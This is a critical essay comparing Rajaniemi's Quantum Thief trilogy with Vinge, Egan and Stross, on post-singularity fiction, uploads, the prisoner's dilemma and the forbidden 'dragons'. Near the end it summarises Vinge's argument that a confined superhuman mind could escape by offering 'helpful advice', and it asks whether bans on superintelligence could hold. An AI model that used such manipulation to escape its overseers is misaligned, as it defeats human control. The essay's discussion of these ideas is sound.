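# Hannu Rajaniemi compared with Greg Egan, Charles Stross and Vernor Vinge

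## Rajaniemi's trilogy and the influences he names

The Jean le Flambeur trilogy by the Finnish writer Hannu Rajaniemi consists of the science fiction novels *The Quantum Thief* (2010), *The Fractal Prince* (2012) and *The Causal Angel* (2014). It follows a gentleman thief through a solar system that a technological singularity remade centuries earlier. The technological singularity is the point at which technology produces minds smarter than humans. The American novelist Vernor Vinge, who did most to spread the idea, held that people living before that point cannot foresee events after it. Stories set after the singularity make up a small genre called post-singularity fiction. Many of their characters are uploads, which are minds copied from people's brains and run as software.

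Reviewers have compared the trilogy with the work of three older writers in particular. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science in San Diego and published his best-known essay on the singularity in 1993. His novels *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) and *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) use different ways to keep humans in a story that superhuman minds should have taken over. Greg Egan (born 1961), an Australian, writes hard science fiction, which tries to keep to known science or to work out its invented science rigorously. The main characters of his *Permutation City* (1994) and *Diaspora* (1997) are mostly software, and much of both books is about how this affects a person's identity. Charles Stross (born 1964) is a British writer who lives in Edinburgh. His *Accelerando* (2005) follows one family over several generations as humans lose control of the economy and then the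 solar system.

### The author

Rajaniemi comes from Ylivieska, a small town in Finland, where the local library made him its Customer of the Year in 1986, at age eight, for borrowing every science book it had, according to Finland Abroad's *Hannu Rajaniemi aims at world domination*, a profile by the Finnish embassy in London. He studied mathematics at Oulu and Cambridge and took a doctorate in mathematical physics at Edinburgh, which the University of Edinburgh's *A novel quantum breakthrough* dates to 2006. He and a fellow doctoral student, Sam Halliday, founded ThinkTank Maths, a consultancy that solved mathematical problems for clients such as the European Space Agency and the UK Ministry of Defence.

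Rajaniemi wrote fiction alongside his work in physics. According to *Hannu Rajaniemi*, a November 2010 interview in SciFiNow, he started writing seriously in 2002 as a member of Writers' Bloc, an Edinburgh group that included Stross and the fantasy novelist Alan Campbell. He remembered "quite a harsh level of criticism" from the group, and said that writing in English, his second language, gave him some distance from it. A short story led him to the literary agent John Jarrold in 2005, but a spam filter delayed their collaboration until 2008. When Jarrold asked him for novel ideas that year, Rajaniemi returned to an old manuscript, struggled with it and got fed up. He then wrote one chapter of a different idea he had set aside, and the publisher Gollancz bought three novels based on those 24 pages.

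The deal intimidated Rajaniemi. He told SciFiNow that he crammed every idea he could into an outline to be worthy of the contract, then spread it over three books when it proved too big for one. This partly explains why the novels are so crowded. He has since published *Summerland* (2018) and *Darkome* (2024) and co-founded biotechnology companies, most recently Red Queen Bio, which Core Memory's *The Startup Trying to Save Us From AI Bioweapons* (2026) describes as a biosecurity firm.

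### The solar system after the singularity

According to Orion's Arm's *Book Review*, people in the trilogy's history perfected uploading in the middle or late 21st century, and the singularity followed soon after. Some centuries later, two powers dominate.

The Sobornost, a collective of uploads, rules the inner solar system. Its rulers are the Founders, a few people whose copies now number in the billions. The gogols work under them. "Gogol" is Rajaniemi's word for an upload, usually one that its owners have copied in large numbers and put to work. He took it from Nikolai Gogol, whose *Dead Souls* is about a swindler who buys dead serfs because they still count as property on paper. The Sobornost wants to copy every mind so that nobody is ever lost. Its members call this the Great Common Task, a phrase that goes back to Nikolai Fyodorov, the founder of Russian Cosmism, who held that humanity's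 common task is to resurrect all the dead.

The Sobornost's rivals are the zoku, communities that descend from online gaming clans. Quantum entanglement, a correlation between particles that persists at any distance, binds the members of a zoku together through devices they call jewels. By the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, so a person whose identity depends on such states cannot become a gogol without losing that identity. The zoku therefore regard the resurrection that the Sobornost offers as death. The Sobornost shuns all quantum technology because it cannot copy such states and so cannot preserve them. All the factions agree that nobody may build a dragon, an inhuman superintelligence that arises from unrestricted optimisation.

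The two powers have already fought one war. It destroyed Jupiter, and some of the zoku now live in exile on Mars (Deighton, 2012, *The Quantum Thief by Hannu Rajaniemi*). Their hosts are the people of the Oubliette, a city of platforms that crosses the Hellas Basin on enormous jointed legs and bans technology from other worlds. Its citizens use time as money. When a citizen runs out, the city moves their mind into a mute machine body. They then do maintenance for a fixed term as one of the Quiet before getting their old body back. A shared store called the exomemory records everything that happens in public and private, and each citizen decides who may see which part.

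Rajaniemi gave two reasons for that last invention. He told SciFiNow that it was a response to the present, in which people generate vast amounts of data that others can misuse, and a way to explore what a society would look like with privacy at the centre of its technology. In Geek Chocolate's interview *Hannu Rajaniemi* in August 2012, he said the story also required it, because total surveillance would have reduced his detective's work to "glorified Googling". He therefore needed a society that values privacy more than solving crimes.

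### The plot

*The Quantum Thief* opens in the Dilemma Prison, a virtual jail near Neptune where the Sobornost holds countless copies of Jean le Flambeur. Mieli, a warrior from the Oort Cloud, breaks one copy out and gives him a body. She serves a Founder, Joséphine Pellegrini, who wants him to steal something and needs him at full strength to do it. He is far from full strength because he hid his memories in the Oubliette long ago and no longer knows what they are.

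On Mars a young detective, Isidore Beautrelet, pursues le Flambeur and discovers that the city's privacy has never worked. Hidden rulers called the cryptarchs have been editing the exomemory, and through it the citizens' memories of their own pasts. Their leader, the secret King of Mars, is another copy of le Flambeur. Meanwhile, the thief learns that his earlier self locked his memories away in such a way that he would have to kill several old friends to recover them. He leaves with only some of his memories and a mysterious box.

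*The Fractal Prince* takes the box to a ruined Earth, where the city of Sirr scavenges artefacts and software from a desert of runaway technology, and where body thieves use stories to enter and seize other people's minds. *The Causal Angel* moves to the zoku. Everyone is now after the Kaminari jewel, a relic that lets its user rewrite the laws of physics if it judges the user's wishes worthy. War spreads across the solar system, and someone uses the jewel. The Sobornost keeps a classical universe where it can go on preserving everything, the zoku get a new one better suited to games, and a door opens for all the le Flambeurs, including those still in prison.

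### Arsène Lupin

The thief is the easiest part of the trilogy to trace to a source. Rajaniemi told the American trade magazine Locus in 2014 that Maurice Leblanc's stories about Arsène Lupin, a French gentleman burglar of the early twentieth century, were among his favourite books between the ages of eight and ten. He told SciFiNow that Leblanc had "a very direct influence" on his first novel, whose character Isidore Beautrelet shares his name with the schoolboy detective in Leblanc's *The Hollow Needle* (1909).

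As an adult, Rajaniemi was interested in the fact that Lupin is not the thief's real name but one he made up. By Rajaniemi's count, he uses more than a hundred other names, and at one stage he runs the police unit that is hunting him. He also keeps trying to reform. After a scheme goes wrong and people close to him get hurt, he joins the Foreign Legion or retires, but before long he is Lupin again. Rajaniemi thought this made him "in a way, a posthuman", and told Geek Chocolate that the question behind the trilogy was roughly whether Lupin could stop being Lupin if he lived after the singularity.

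Leblanc's Lupin can change only his face and his papers, so when he relapses, a reader can suppose that the change never went deep enough. Le Flambeur can edit his memories and swap his body, so if he still goes back to stealing, something other than his memories or his body must be the reason.

Rajaniemi planned each volume around one candidate for what makes a person who he is. The first book deals with memory, which is the past. The second deals with consciousness, the present, as a story that people tell themselves. For this he drew on the *Arabian Nights*, whose narrator Scheherazade must keep nesting tales inside tales to avoid being killed in the morning, and on the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter argues that a self is a "strange loop", a pattern that represents itself, and that it can extend beyond one brain because people who know each other carry models of each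 other, which contain further models. Rajaniemi told Jewell, in *Author Interview*, that he had followed this idea to its logical conclusion, where somebody could use it to invade another mind. He based the body thieves on this possibility. For the third book, and the future, he chose games, in which people pick who they will be and then accept the rules that come with the part. The zoku draw heavily on the tabletop and live-action role-playing games he had played in the Nordic countries.

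According to SF Encyclopedia's *Rajaniemi, Hannu*, the thief's surname is a homage to *Bob le Flambeur*, Jean-Pierre Melville's 1956 film about an ageing gambler. That seems likely enough, though it is the critic's observation rather than Rajaniemi's.

### Robert Axelrod and the Dilemma Prison

Rajaniemi thought of the prison before he thought of the prisoner. He told Locus that he read *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, soon after moving to Edinburgh, and that it gave him the idea of a jail that would use Axelrod's results to reform criminals.

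Axelrod's subject was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting is always the better move in a single round because it scores 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So two players who both choose sensibly score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 by cooperating.

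Repetition changes this because a player can respond to what the other did last time. Axelrod invited people to submit strategies as computer programs and ran them against each other. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

| Match | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat against tit for tat | 30 | 30 |
| Constant defector against tit for tat | 14 | 9 |
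| Constant defector against constant defector | 10 | 10 |

The constant defector gets 5 in the first round and then, because tit for tat retaliates, 1 in each of the other nine. It beats tit for tat 14 to 9 but still does badly overall, because its score is far below the 30 that two tit for tat players each get. Which strategy does better depends on who else is playing. Suppose a share *p* of a large population plays tit for tat, everyone else always defects, and players meet at random. Tit for tat then averages 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) and defection averages 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*), so tit for tat does better when *p* exceeds 1/17, or about 6 percent. If successful strategies also spread, a small minority of reciprocators can take over.

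Rajaniemi turned this into a prison system. He told Locus that he imagined an enormous simulated dilemma in which the inmates play round after round and evolve into altruists. Wolfe (2010), in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Hannu Rajaniemi*, described the result as an infinity of glass cells in which prisoners battle millions of copies of themselves, watched by immortal minds called Archons. The publisher's blurb in Books from Scotland's *The Quantum Thief* calls them "Axelrod Archons", so this is another openly acknowledged influence. Uploading makes the scheme workable because a jailer who can copy inmates can actually run the selection.

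The prison may not produce better people. Tit for tat cooperates because cooperation scores well, but defection scores better when the end is in sight. A player who cooperates with tit for tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets 32 points instead of 30. If both players know which round is the last, the same reasoning leads them to defect in the ninth, then the eighth, and so on back to the first. Axelrod's result depends on a future without a known end. Immortal prisoners have one, but an inmate who has learned to cooperate under those conditions may have learned only how to score. The prison also contains a being called the All-Defector, who by the third book plans to rewrite the laws of physics before the inhabitants of any other universe can.

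After Rajaniemi thought of the prison, he wondered who would be inside. He wanted a criminal readers could like, which brought him back to Lupin. Lupin fits the prison very well, because it is meant to make people change and he is famous for being unable to.

### Other names, and three absent ones

Geek Chocolate also asked Rajaniemi about his influences. He named Roger Zelazny, the American author of *Lord of Light* (1967), and Ian McDonald, a novelist from Northern Ireland whose "richness of language and imagination" he tries to emulate. He could not "immediately name any direct science fictional influences" beyond those two, but outside the genre he added Leblanc, Arthur Conan Doyle and the Finnish historical novelist Mika Waltari. The Founders look rather like the colony ship's crew in *Lord of Light*, who use technology to live as Hindu gods and move from body to body, so Rajaniemi might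 have taken the idea from Zelazny. That comparison comes from reading the novels side by side; Rajaniemi himself praised Zelazny's imagery and his use of a mythology that popular media had neglected.

In 2014 he gave Locus a longer account of his early reading. He started with Jules Verne, H. G. Wells and Isaac Asimov, then read Robert Heinlein and Zelazny as his English improved. Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), which he read in Finnish, left "a huge impression" on him. He singled out its brain towers, giant artificial minds that design the next human species.

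Neither list includes Egan, Stross or Vinge. Rajaniemi also did not name any of them as an influence to SciFiNow, Jewell or the Finnish embassy, or in the EU-China International Literary Festival's *Consciousness loops can actually inhabit another person’s consciousness*. The SciFiNow piece mentions Stross only as a fellow member of Writers' Bloc.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. "Immediately" and "direct" are both hedges, and he was answering on the spot. The Locus text online is an extract, and Tachyon Publications' *Locus interviews Hannu Rajaniemi* refers readers to the November print issue for the rest. He also talked at length to the Guardian in 2010 and 2011, to the World SF Blog in 2011, and for over 90 minutes to Danaylov (2014), in *Sci-Fi Author Hannu Rajaniemi on his Quantum Thief Trilogy*, where the singularity was one of the topics. The absence therefore holds only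 for six particular interviews.

Rajaniemi told *Locus* that he was interested in "post-singularity, posthuman ideas" around the time he moved to Edinburgh, but he didn't say whose. Stross was then publishing the stories that became *Accelerando*, and from 2002 the two men attended the same workshop. Stross could have influenced him, but this doesn't prove that he did. Much of what the four writers share may instead come from transhumanist ideas that circulated on mailing lists and blogs.

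The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*, makes the most detailed case for Rajaniemi's use of that stock, from game theory to Cosmism (which, Gwern reports, Rajaniemi remembers discussing with Stross). The review's central argument is an answer to the Lupin question. Gwern argues that where anyone can copy or alter a mind, the characters keep an identity through what they want, so living forever requires wanting the same thing forever. On this reading, le Flambeur arranged his own imprisonment because the Dilemma Prison was the one place that might turn him into somebody kinder.

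Posting on X as hannu on 13 March 2024, Rajaniemi wrote that Gwern "perfectly nails the emotional core of the trilogy" and had found easter eggs he thought no one ever would. He said the review "may be my favorite review of all time." His praise is good evidence that he accepts the reading of the thief as a prisoner of his own identity, but much weaker evidence for any particular remark about sources. For example, Gwern says that Peter Beagle's fantasy novel *The Last Unicorn* helped inspire the trilogy, but Rajaniemi did not mention that book in his post.

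## Stories after superhuman intelligence: Rajaniemi and Vernor Vinge

Rajaniemi took on a problem that Vinge had described decades earlier, whether or not he learned anything from Vinge directly. If technology produces minds far smarter than ours, an author with an ordinary mind has to find a reason there is still a story ordinary readers can follow.

### Vinge's argument

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) claimed that technology would soon create minds with greater than human intelligence. He listed four ways this could happen, any one of which would be enough: computers might become intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the brain. Based mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, he wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or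 after 2030.

Vinge next argued that smarter minds make faster progress, including in building minds. He took this from the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that outdoes people at every intellectual activity can therefore design a better machine, which can design a better one again. Vinge compared this with evolution. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die, whereas humans can imagine the result thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would leave us about as far behind as we have left the animals.

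Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people on this side of it. That conclusion requires minds that differ from ours in kind and not only in speed, because we might still understand a very fast world if someone played it back slowly. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and anything beyond that "strong superhumanity". To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence dealt only with the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to the future.

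We can still predict some things about an intelligence greater than ours. GreaterWrong's *Vinge law* illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play just as well, so a weaker player can't predict them, but can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Similarly, Rajaniemi's characters have a fair idea of how an encounter with a dragon would end, even if they couldn't say what the dragon would do to bring that about.

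### John Campbell's reply

Vinge ran into the difficulty at the start of his career. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in *Analog* in 1966, is about a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence. The obvious sequel would have been about the first amplified human. He never wrote it, but he once tried something similar, and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, sent it back with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

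Vinge tells this in a note from his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), which GreaterWrong reproduces. He explains that an author can describe a machine he couldn't build, and that a bright man like Mark Twain could predict television, but that an author can't supply thoughts he is unable to think. Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage or show them as children, in disguise or, as a comic last resort, senile.

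By 1993 Vinge thought hard science fiction as a whole had the same trouble. Its writers, he said, "felt an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their own extrapolations led to it within decades. Vinge regretted this because he liked stories on the scale of Olaf Stapledon's, with interstellar empires. He told Blaschke that even interplanetary empires now seemed likely to belong to a time after humans, which he called "sad" because neither he nor his readers were posthuman.

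### Missing the singularity, or living where it can't happen

The characters in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) miss humanity's disappearance because they are travelling into the far future inside bobbles, stasis fields where no time passes. They come out to find an Earth that humanity has left, "like an abandoned playground" in the words of The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. They don't know whether everyone else died or turned into something greater. The people who entered their bobbles last have the most advanced equipment, so readers can see how quickly technology was advancing just before the end. The book becomes a detective story when somebody commits a murder.

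Rajaniemi also put a detective into a world after the singularity. Wolfe thought readers of *The Quantum Thief* eventually took some comfort in finding that it was about a boy detective and a master thief. A mystery helps in both books because readers know what would count as solving it, however strange the setting. Rajaniemi took his from Leblanc, so it need not have come from Vinge.

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge changed the laws of nature to keep superhuman minds at a distance. His galaxy has four concentric zones. Intelligence can't exist in the Unthinking Depths at the core. Around them is the Slow Zone, which includes Earth and permits only limited AI and nothing faster than light. Further out, in the Beyond, machines can be superhuman and ships can travel faster than light. Godlike beings called Powers live in the outermost zone, the Transcend.

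The plot starts when human researchers wake a malign Power, the Blight, which then takes over one civilisation after another. Much of the book happens on a planet with roughly medieval technology, where two stranded children fall into the hands of rival groups of Tines. These are doglike aliens that are individually no cleverer than dogs but form a person when four or more think together. Most of the scenes therefore involve characters of roughly human intelligence. The zones also determine the ending, because the weapon against the Blight pushes the Slow Zone outwards over it.

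Vinge didn't claim that any of this was likely. He told Blaschke that the zones were a "gimmick" that gave him "a very tunable restriction on progress". In a later interview with Richard Marshall, he listed such zones among his tools as a writer, calling them "magical assumptions". The zones would also explain why we have never detected aliens, since nothing superhuman could function near Earth.

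### Dragons

Vinge also told Blaschke that readers of hard science fiction can often spot what the author has added to keep the background intelligible. Either superhuman minds don't exist yet, or something constrains them or forces them offstage. In Rajaniemi's trilogy, the dragon serves this purpose.

Gwern contrasts Vinge and Rajaniemi in a note to the review of the trilogy. Vinge invented physics that rules out superhuman intelligence in some places, so that stories can be set there. In Rajaniemi's solar system, superhuman intelligence is possible, but it produces dragons, which sacrifice every human value to power and growth. A world full of dragons would have no moral worth, and they are too powerful to use except as a last resort, so the factions forbid them and build everything from human-like minds or ordinary software.

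Hardly anyone else has compared Rajaniemi and Vinge directly. Wolfe compared Rajaniemi with Stross but didn't mention Vinge. Locus' *Vernor Vinge* (2008) says that many science fiction writers used Vinge's 1993 paper as a starting point, which makes an indirect influence on Rajaniemi plausible, but the article appeared two years before *The Quantum Thief*. Both men also admired Stapledon, so some of the likeness may come from him. Rajaniemi's praise for Gwern's review doesn't settle the question either, because at least part of Gwern's note was written after that praise. The note mentions that Vinge died shortly after the review was finished, and Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* dates his death to 20 March 2024, a week after Rajaniemi's post.

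The novels support most of what Gwern says, but Gwern's comparison with nuclear bombs describes the arrangement better than the word "ban", which makes it sound too tidy. The reader's guide *Wiki/Glossary for The Quantum Thief / The Fractal Prince* says that the Sobornost itself created the dragons in an attempt to improve on the human mind. They turned out to have no consciousness and no "self loop", which in Hofstadter's terms means they have no self, and the Sobornost had to confine them in virtual environments. Gwern adds that somebody uses one to destroy Earth, and that guarding the others may be one reason why the Sobornost hasn't conquered everybody else. So dragons exist throughout the trilogy, and the agreement is mostly about leaving them where they are.

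The Orion's Arm reviewer found super-intelligent posthuman minds "all over the place" in *The Quantum Thief*, which seems to contradict Gwern. Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity resolves this. A Founder who commands billions of fast copies of himself is enormously powerful, but each copy is still a human mind with human grudges. The Sobornost is therefore weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, while Rajaniemi's dragons are strongly superhuman. No critic appears to have applied the distinction this way, but it explains how a novel full of near-gods remains readable. An author can spend months on a plan that a fast character thinks up in a second, but extra time doesn't help him write a mind of a different kind.

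Rajaniemi also followed Vinge's old advice and kept his gods mostly offstage. As a review in Strange Horizons points out, the Sobornost drives much of the first book's action, but readers follow that action through le Flambeur, who wants his memories, and Mieli, who wants her girlfriend back. Joséphine Pellegrini often speaks through Mieli's body. Similarly, in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a Power deals with humans through a man called Pham Nuwen. Stories had gods speaking through mortals long before science fiction, so this similarity is poor evidence that Rajaniemi borrowed from Vinge.

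### Uploads before AI

In 2012 Geek Chocolate suggested to Rajaniemi that *The Quantum Thief* took a very pessimistic view of humanity. He agreed that the Sobornost and parts of the Oubliette were deliberately bleak, and called them "counter arguments to some of the wilder transhumanist fantasies". He said that some elements of human nature might not change, and that if uploading came before full artificial intelligence, or if artificial intelligence proved impossible, people would end up in a digital world quite incompatible with normal human values. He saw the potential for "massive human suffering" in that, although he had given other societies in the books more balance.

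The trilogy needs both this explanation and the dragons. Because uploading came first, the Founders could build an empire out of copied people before there was any alternative. The dragons explain why nobody switched to something better afterwards. SelfAwarePatterns' *A darker vision of the post singularity* (2015) reports that Rajaniemi also had a more practical motive. According to the review, he said in an interview it doesn't identify that dangerous AI was a useful plot device because it kept the story between human-like agents, and that he didn't necessarily expect it to happen.

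In *Rajaniemi, Hannu -- The Quantum Thief*, a short review of the first book, Andrew Plotkin noticed another advantage. He observed that there is no AI and that all the hard work seems to require uploaded copies of actual people, so Rajaniemi can show off the technology of a world beyond scarcity while "still having, you know, scarcity". Plotkin thought this must be deliberate. He added that it would be "caddish" to point out that people who can upload a mind should also be able to clone it, and then they wouldn't need the slave farms or the pirates who steal brains.

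He is right that copying undermines one motive for piracy. A Sobornost that can run a million copies of one good engineer has little reason to kidnap a second. But it also wants minds because the Great Common Task is to save everybody. Copying the engineer doesn't save his neighbour, so the pirates still have a reason to kidnap him too. Cloning doesn't end the slavery either, since the clones do the work.

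Editing would be a better answer to the slave farms than cloning, though Plotkin doesn't mention it. An owner could alter a copy so that it enjoys the work, or cut away everything the work doesn't require. But an owner who keeps cutting will eventually have a very capable optimiser with no self, which is close to the glossary's description of a dragon. The ban therefore gives the Sobornost a reason to leave its workers recognisably human, which is also why their condition is so horrible.

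Vinge had arrived at something similar. The villains of *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), set in the Slow Zone, have no strong AI, so they infect people with an obsession called Focus and use them as components. In his novella "The Cookie Monster" (2003), office workers discover that they are uploads whose owner keeps restarting them. In the 1993 paper, he had already imagined human-equivalent minds working inside larger ones, with a single-mindedness we would regard as insane. These parallels come from comparing the works, and there is no evidence that Rajaniemi had any of them in mind.

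### Would the ban hold?

Vinge had considered prohibition and rejected it. He wrote in 1993 that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Much later, he told Marshall that no tyranny could stop the singularity either, and that only a nuclear war or something equally destructive could stop it.

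This assumes that superintelligence benefits whoever gets it first, just as defecting benefits a player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Rajaniemi's dragons give him a good reply to Vinge on this point. If a dragon consumes its maker along with everyone else, the lone defector does worse than by cooperating, so a faction that wants to survive should hold back even if it doesn't trust its rivals.

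The reply works only while everyone knows what a dragon is and has something to lose. Vinge was talking about every advance, including the small ones, and a faction that improves its minds a little each year may pass the dangerous point without noticing. The rule that minds must be human-like helps, because it is easier to check where a mind came from than how clever it is, but repeated editing would weaken the rule. A faction that expects to be wiped out anyway has no reason to keep the agreement.

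The Sobornost already holds dragons captive. Vinge thought it was hopeless to confine even a weakly superhuman mind. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One day for the masters would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to escape. The Sobornost's jailers are uploads and can run fast too, so they might avoid that disadvantage, but they would still be guarding something smarter than themselves.

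Vinge's zones have none of these weaknesses, since nobody can break a law of physics. But they exist only because the story needs them and because they explain the quiet sky. Rajaniemi's ban is better motivated, because it follows from what dragons are and what his characters fear. It is much harder to believe that the ban would last for centuries, and some of his plot comes from its failure to do so.

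Even a lasting ban would leave a problem Vinge described in 1993. He wrote that a mind that never grows can't live forever, because within a few millennia it would be more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person, while one that does grow may end up with little fellow feeling for the mind it started as. Rajaniemi's factions have more or less chosen repetition by refusing to make anything much beyond the human. Le Flambeur steals, reforms and steals again, while Pellegrini goes on wanting him back. Gwern thinks immortality in the trilogy requires wanting the same things forever, but doesn't cite Vinge's passage. Rajaniemi didn't need Vinge for the pattern, because Leblanc's Lupin had been repeating it since before the First World War.

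## Copied minds and physics: Rajaniemi and Greg Egan

Wolfe compared Rajaniemi with Greg Egan in his 2010 review of *The Quantum Thief*, written when the novel came out. He could think of about four ways to read it, and called the most obvious one "Greg Egan-style radical hard SF". He was thinking of the opening chapters, which mention warminds, spimescapes and weaponised Bose-Einstein condensates with almost no explanation. He suspected that Rajaniemi, like Egan, "knows exactly what he's talking about". But he found "as much of Maurice Leblanc as of Greg Egan" in the book, and also mentioned Alfred Bester, Philip K. Dick and Kim Stanley Robinson. He thought the central technology, the Oubliette's privacy system, gevulot, was closer to Dick.

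Charles Stross went further in a comment on *A Writer to Watch* (2010), a post by the novelist Michael Swanwick on the blog Flogging Babel. He wrote that Rajaniemi was playing with "hard physics in the key of Greg Egan, only not so clunkily". Stross wasn't a neutral judge, since he knew Rajaniemi from Writers' Bloc and endorsed the book on its cover.

Neither man claimed that Rajaniemi learned anything from Egan. Karen Burnham, who wrote a book about Egan, said in Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Karen Burnham* (2021) that *Permutation City* did about as much with uploading as anyone could at the time, and that many authors noticed. She listed six writers who have been open about Egan's influence, and Rajaniemi isn't one of them. But she meant the list only as examples, and ideas as widely used as Egan's can reach a writer who has never read his books.

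### Copies and the dust theory

In *Permutation City* (1994), Egan calls an upload a Copy. A Copy is a simulated brain and body in a simulated place, and it has to pay for its computing time. According to Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, even the richest Copies run seventeen times slower than flesh-and-blood people, so they experience about three weeks in a calendar year. Poorer Copies end up in "slow clubs", which run slower still.

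The novel's main argument starts with experiments that Paul Durham runs on a Copy of himself. In one of them, the computer jumps the Copy's mental state ten seconds ahead and then calculates the intervening states backwards. The Copy still experiences the ten seconds in the usual order. Durham concludes that it doesn't matter when or where a computer works out the states of a mind, as long as the states fit together. But then the computer seems unnecessary, because the right states should add up to the same experience if they occur anywhere in the universe, in any order. Durham calls these scattered events "dust", and his dust theory is that every possible mind already exists in it.

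In *The Dust Theory*, Egan answers objections that readers had been sending him for almost thirteen years. He concedes that the ten-second jump is almost certainly impossible, because nobody could find the later state without first computing thousands of states in between. He included it because it was the simplest way to dramatise the idea. He also agrees that the experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's final state, including its memory of having noticed nothing, follows from its initial state however the computer does the sums.

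Egan doesn't take the dust theory very seriously, although he hasn't heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. A common objection is that the states of a mind must cause one another, not merely fit together. Egan answers that, according to the theory, causation is nothing more than correlations between states. He thinks the orderliness of the world is better evidence against the theory. If every arrangement of dust that contained an observer were real, observers surrounded by chaos would vastly outnumber those who see uniform physical laws, so we should expect to see chaos ourselves.

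Rajaniemi has a similar attitude to his own material. He told Geek Chocolate that he used a couple of ideas from the philosophy of mind in *The Fractal Prince* because they make a nice playground, though he doesn't "necessarily believe in" them.

### Citizens and gogols

Egan told Farr (1997), in *Piffle interview*, that *Diaspora* (1997) begins about a thousand years from now, when most of human civilisation has moved inside computers. The novel's software citizens live in communities called polises, and many never had a body. In an interview with Marisa O'Keeffe the following year, Egan said that uploading was still difficult and traumatic in *Permutation City*, whereas in *Diaspora* he wanted being software to seem ordinary.

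*Orphanogenesis*, the opening chapter, which Egan also published separately (Egan, 1997), follows the birth of one such citizen. A program called the conceptory grows the mind from a seed of a billion short instructions, a thousand of which it picks at random from untested ones. It watches for signs of damage and can stop the process at any point until the mind becomes aware of itself. From then on the mind is a citizen, and nobody can alter it without its consent. The founders built this rule into the deepest level of the polis, so nobody can break it. A citizen who goes mad may therefore be left to suffer, too damaged to authorise help or even to choose to die, which Egan calls "an inalienable right to madness and suffering".

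Rajaniemi's gogols have no such right, and people trade in them. Wolfe's review of *The Fractal Prince* describes Abu Nuwas, a wealthy gogol merchant. The city of Sirr needs his vote, so a leading family assigns its daughter to keep him company. Gogols also do work that no employee would accept. *A Puzzle Box of a Quest Fantasy* (Goldschlager, 2012) quotes a battle scene in which even the warhead of a tiny missile contains a mind. Gwern mentions a nuclear gun that fires minds into space, since an emulated brain can withstand acceleration that would crush a body.

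A poor Copy may slow down or stop because it has trouble paying for its computer. Egan's character Peer copes with this by cutting his ties with the outside world, after which he can't tell whether his next thought takes a second or a thousand years. That wouldn't help a gogol, which runs on a computer that belongs to someone else. Its owner can run it as fast as he likes and decide what it experiences.

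Egan's uploads aren't all free either. Durham denies his Copy the option of shutting itself down, which makes it something like a gogol owned by its own original. In *The Dust Theory*, Egan says his biggest regret about the novel concerns a similar case, in which his characters let intelligent life evolve inside a simulation. He realised years later that anyone who did this would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient creatures would struggle and die along the way. None of the critics discussed here draws these parallels with the gogols, which come from comparing the novels.

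The two writers also differ on how much human nature will change. Egan told O'Keeffe that it is "a physical thing" and that we will eventually transform it as much as we like. In another interview, he complained that some authors are so eager for readers to relate to their characters that they pretend nothing important will change. Rajaniemi thought more of human nature might last. He told Geek Chocolate that old things remain inside complex systems "as kind of fossils", and admitted that this also gave him an excuse to include things his readers would recognise.

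### What makes a copy the same person

Copying is a problem for the ordinary idea of a person because one person can become two. If both are the same person as the original, they should also be the same person as each other, but they can't be if one is at home having breakfast and the other is inside a missile.

Durham's experiments suggest that a person is a pattern that can move to different hardware without harm. But the copy and the original start to diverge immediately because they have different experiences. Farnell notes that *Permutation City* calls them "irreversibly different people". If they are, copying doesn't save the original from dying. Peer takes this divergence to an extreme, editing himself so often that only faint memories connect one version to the next. He eventually stops pretending that one real person lasts through all the changes.

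The Founders can't be so relaxed, because each governs through copies and needs to know which ones to trust. A thief could copy a key or extract a password from a captured mind. On Gwern's reading, they therefore judge a copy by what it wants. Each has a Founder code, a memory that fixes the desire. Matjek Chen's is the memory of his father's assassination, which left him determined to defeat death, and Joséphine Pellegrini's is of her dying wish that le Flambeur would come back to her.

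Goldschlager partly supports this, pointing out that the members of a Founder's "copyclan" hold more or fewer of the key memories depending on their task. They all still count as chens or pellegrinis, so the Founders can't require a complete set of memories. Mieli has no clan and worries that letting Pellegrini copy her has made her worth less as an individual. An army of her copies later dies in battle, and Goldschlager thinks this restores her sense of honour.

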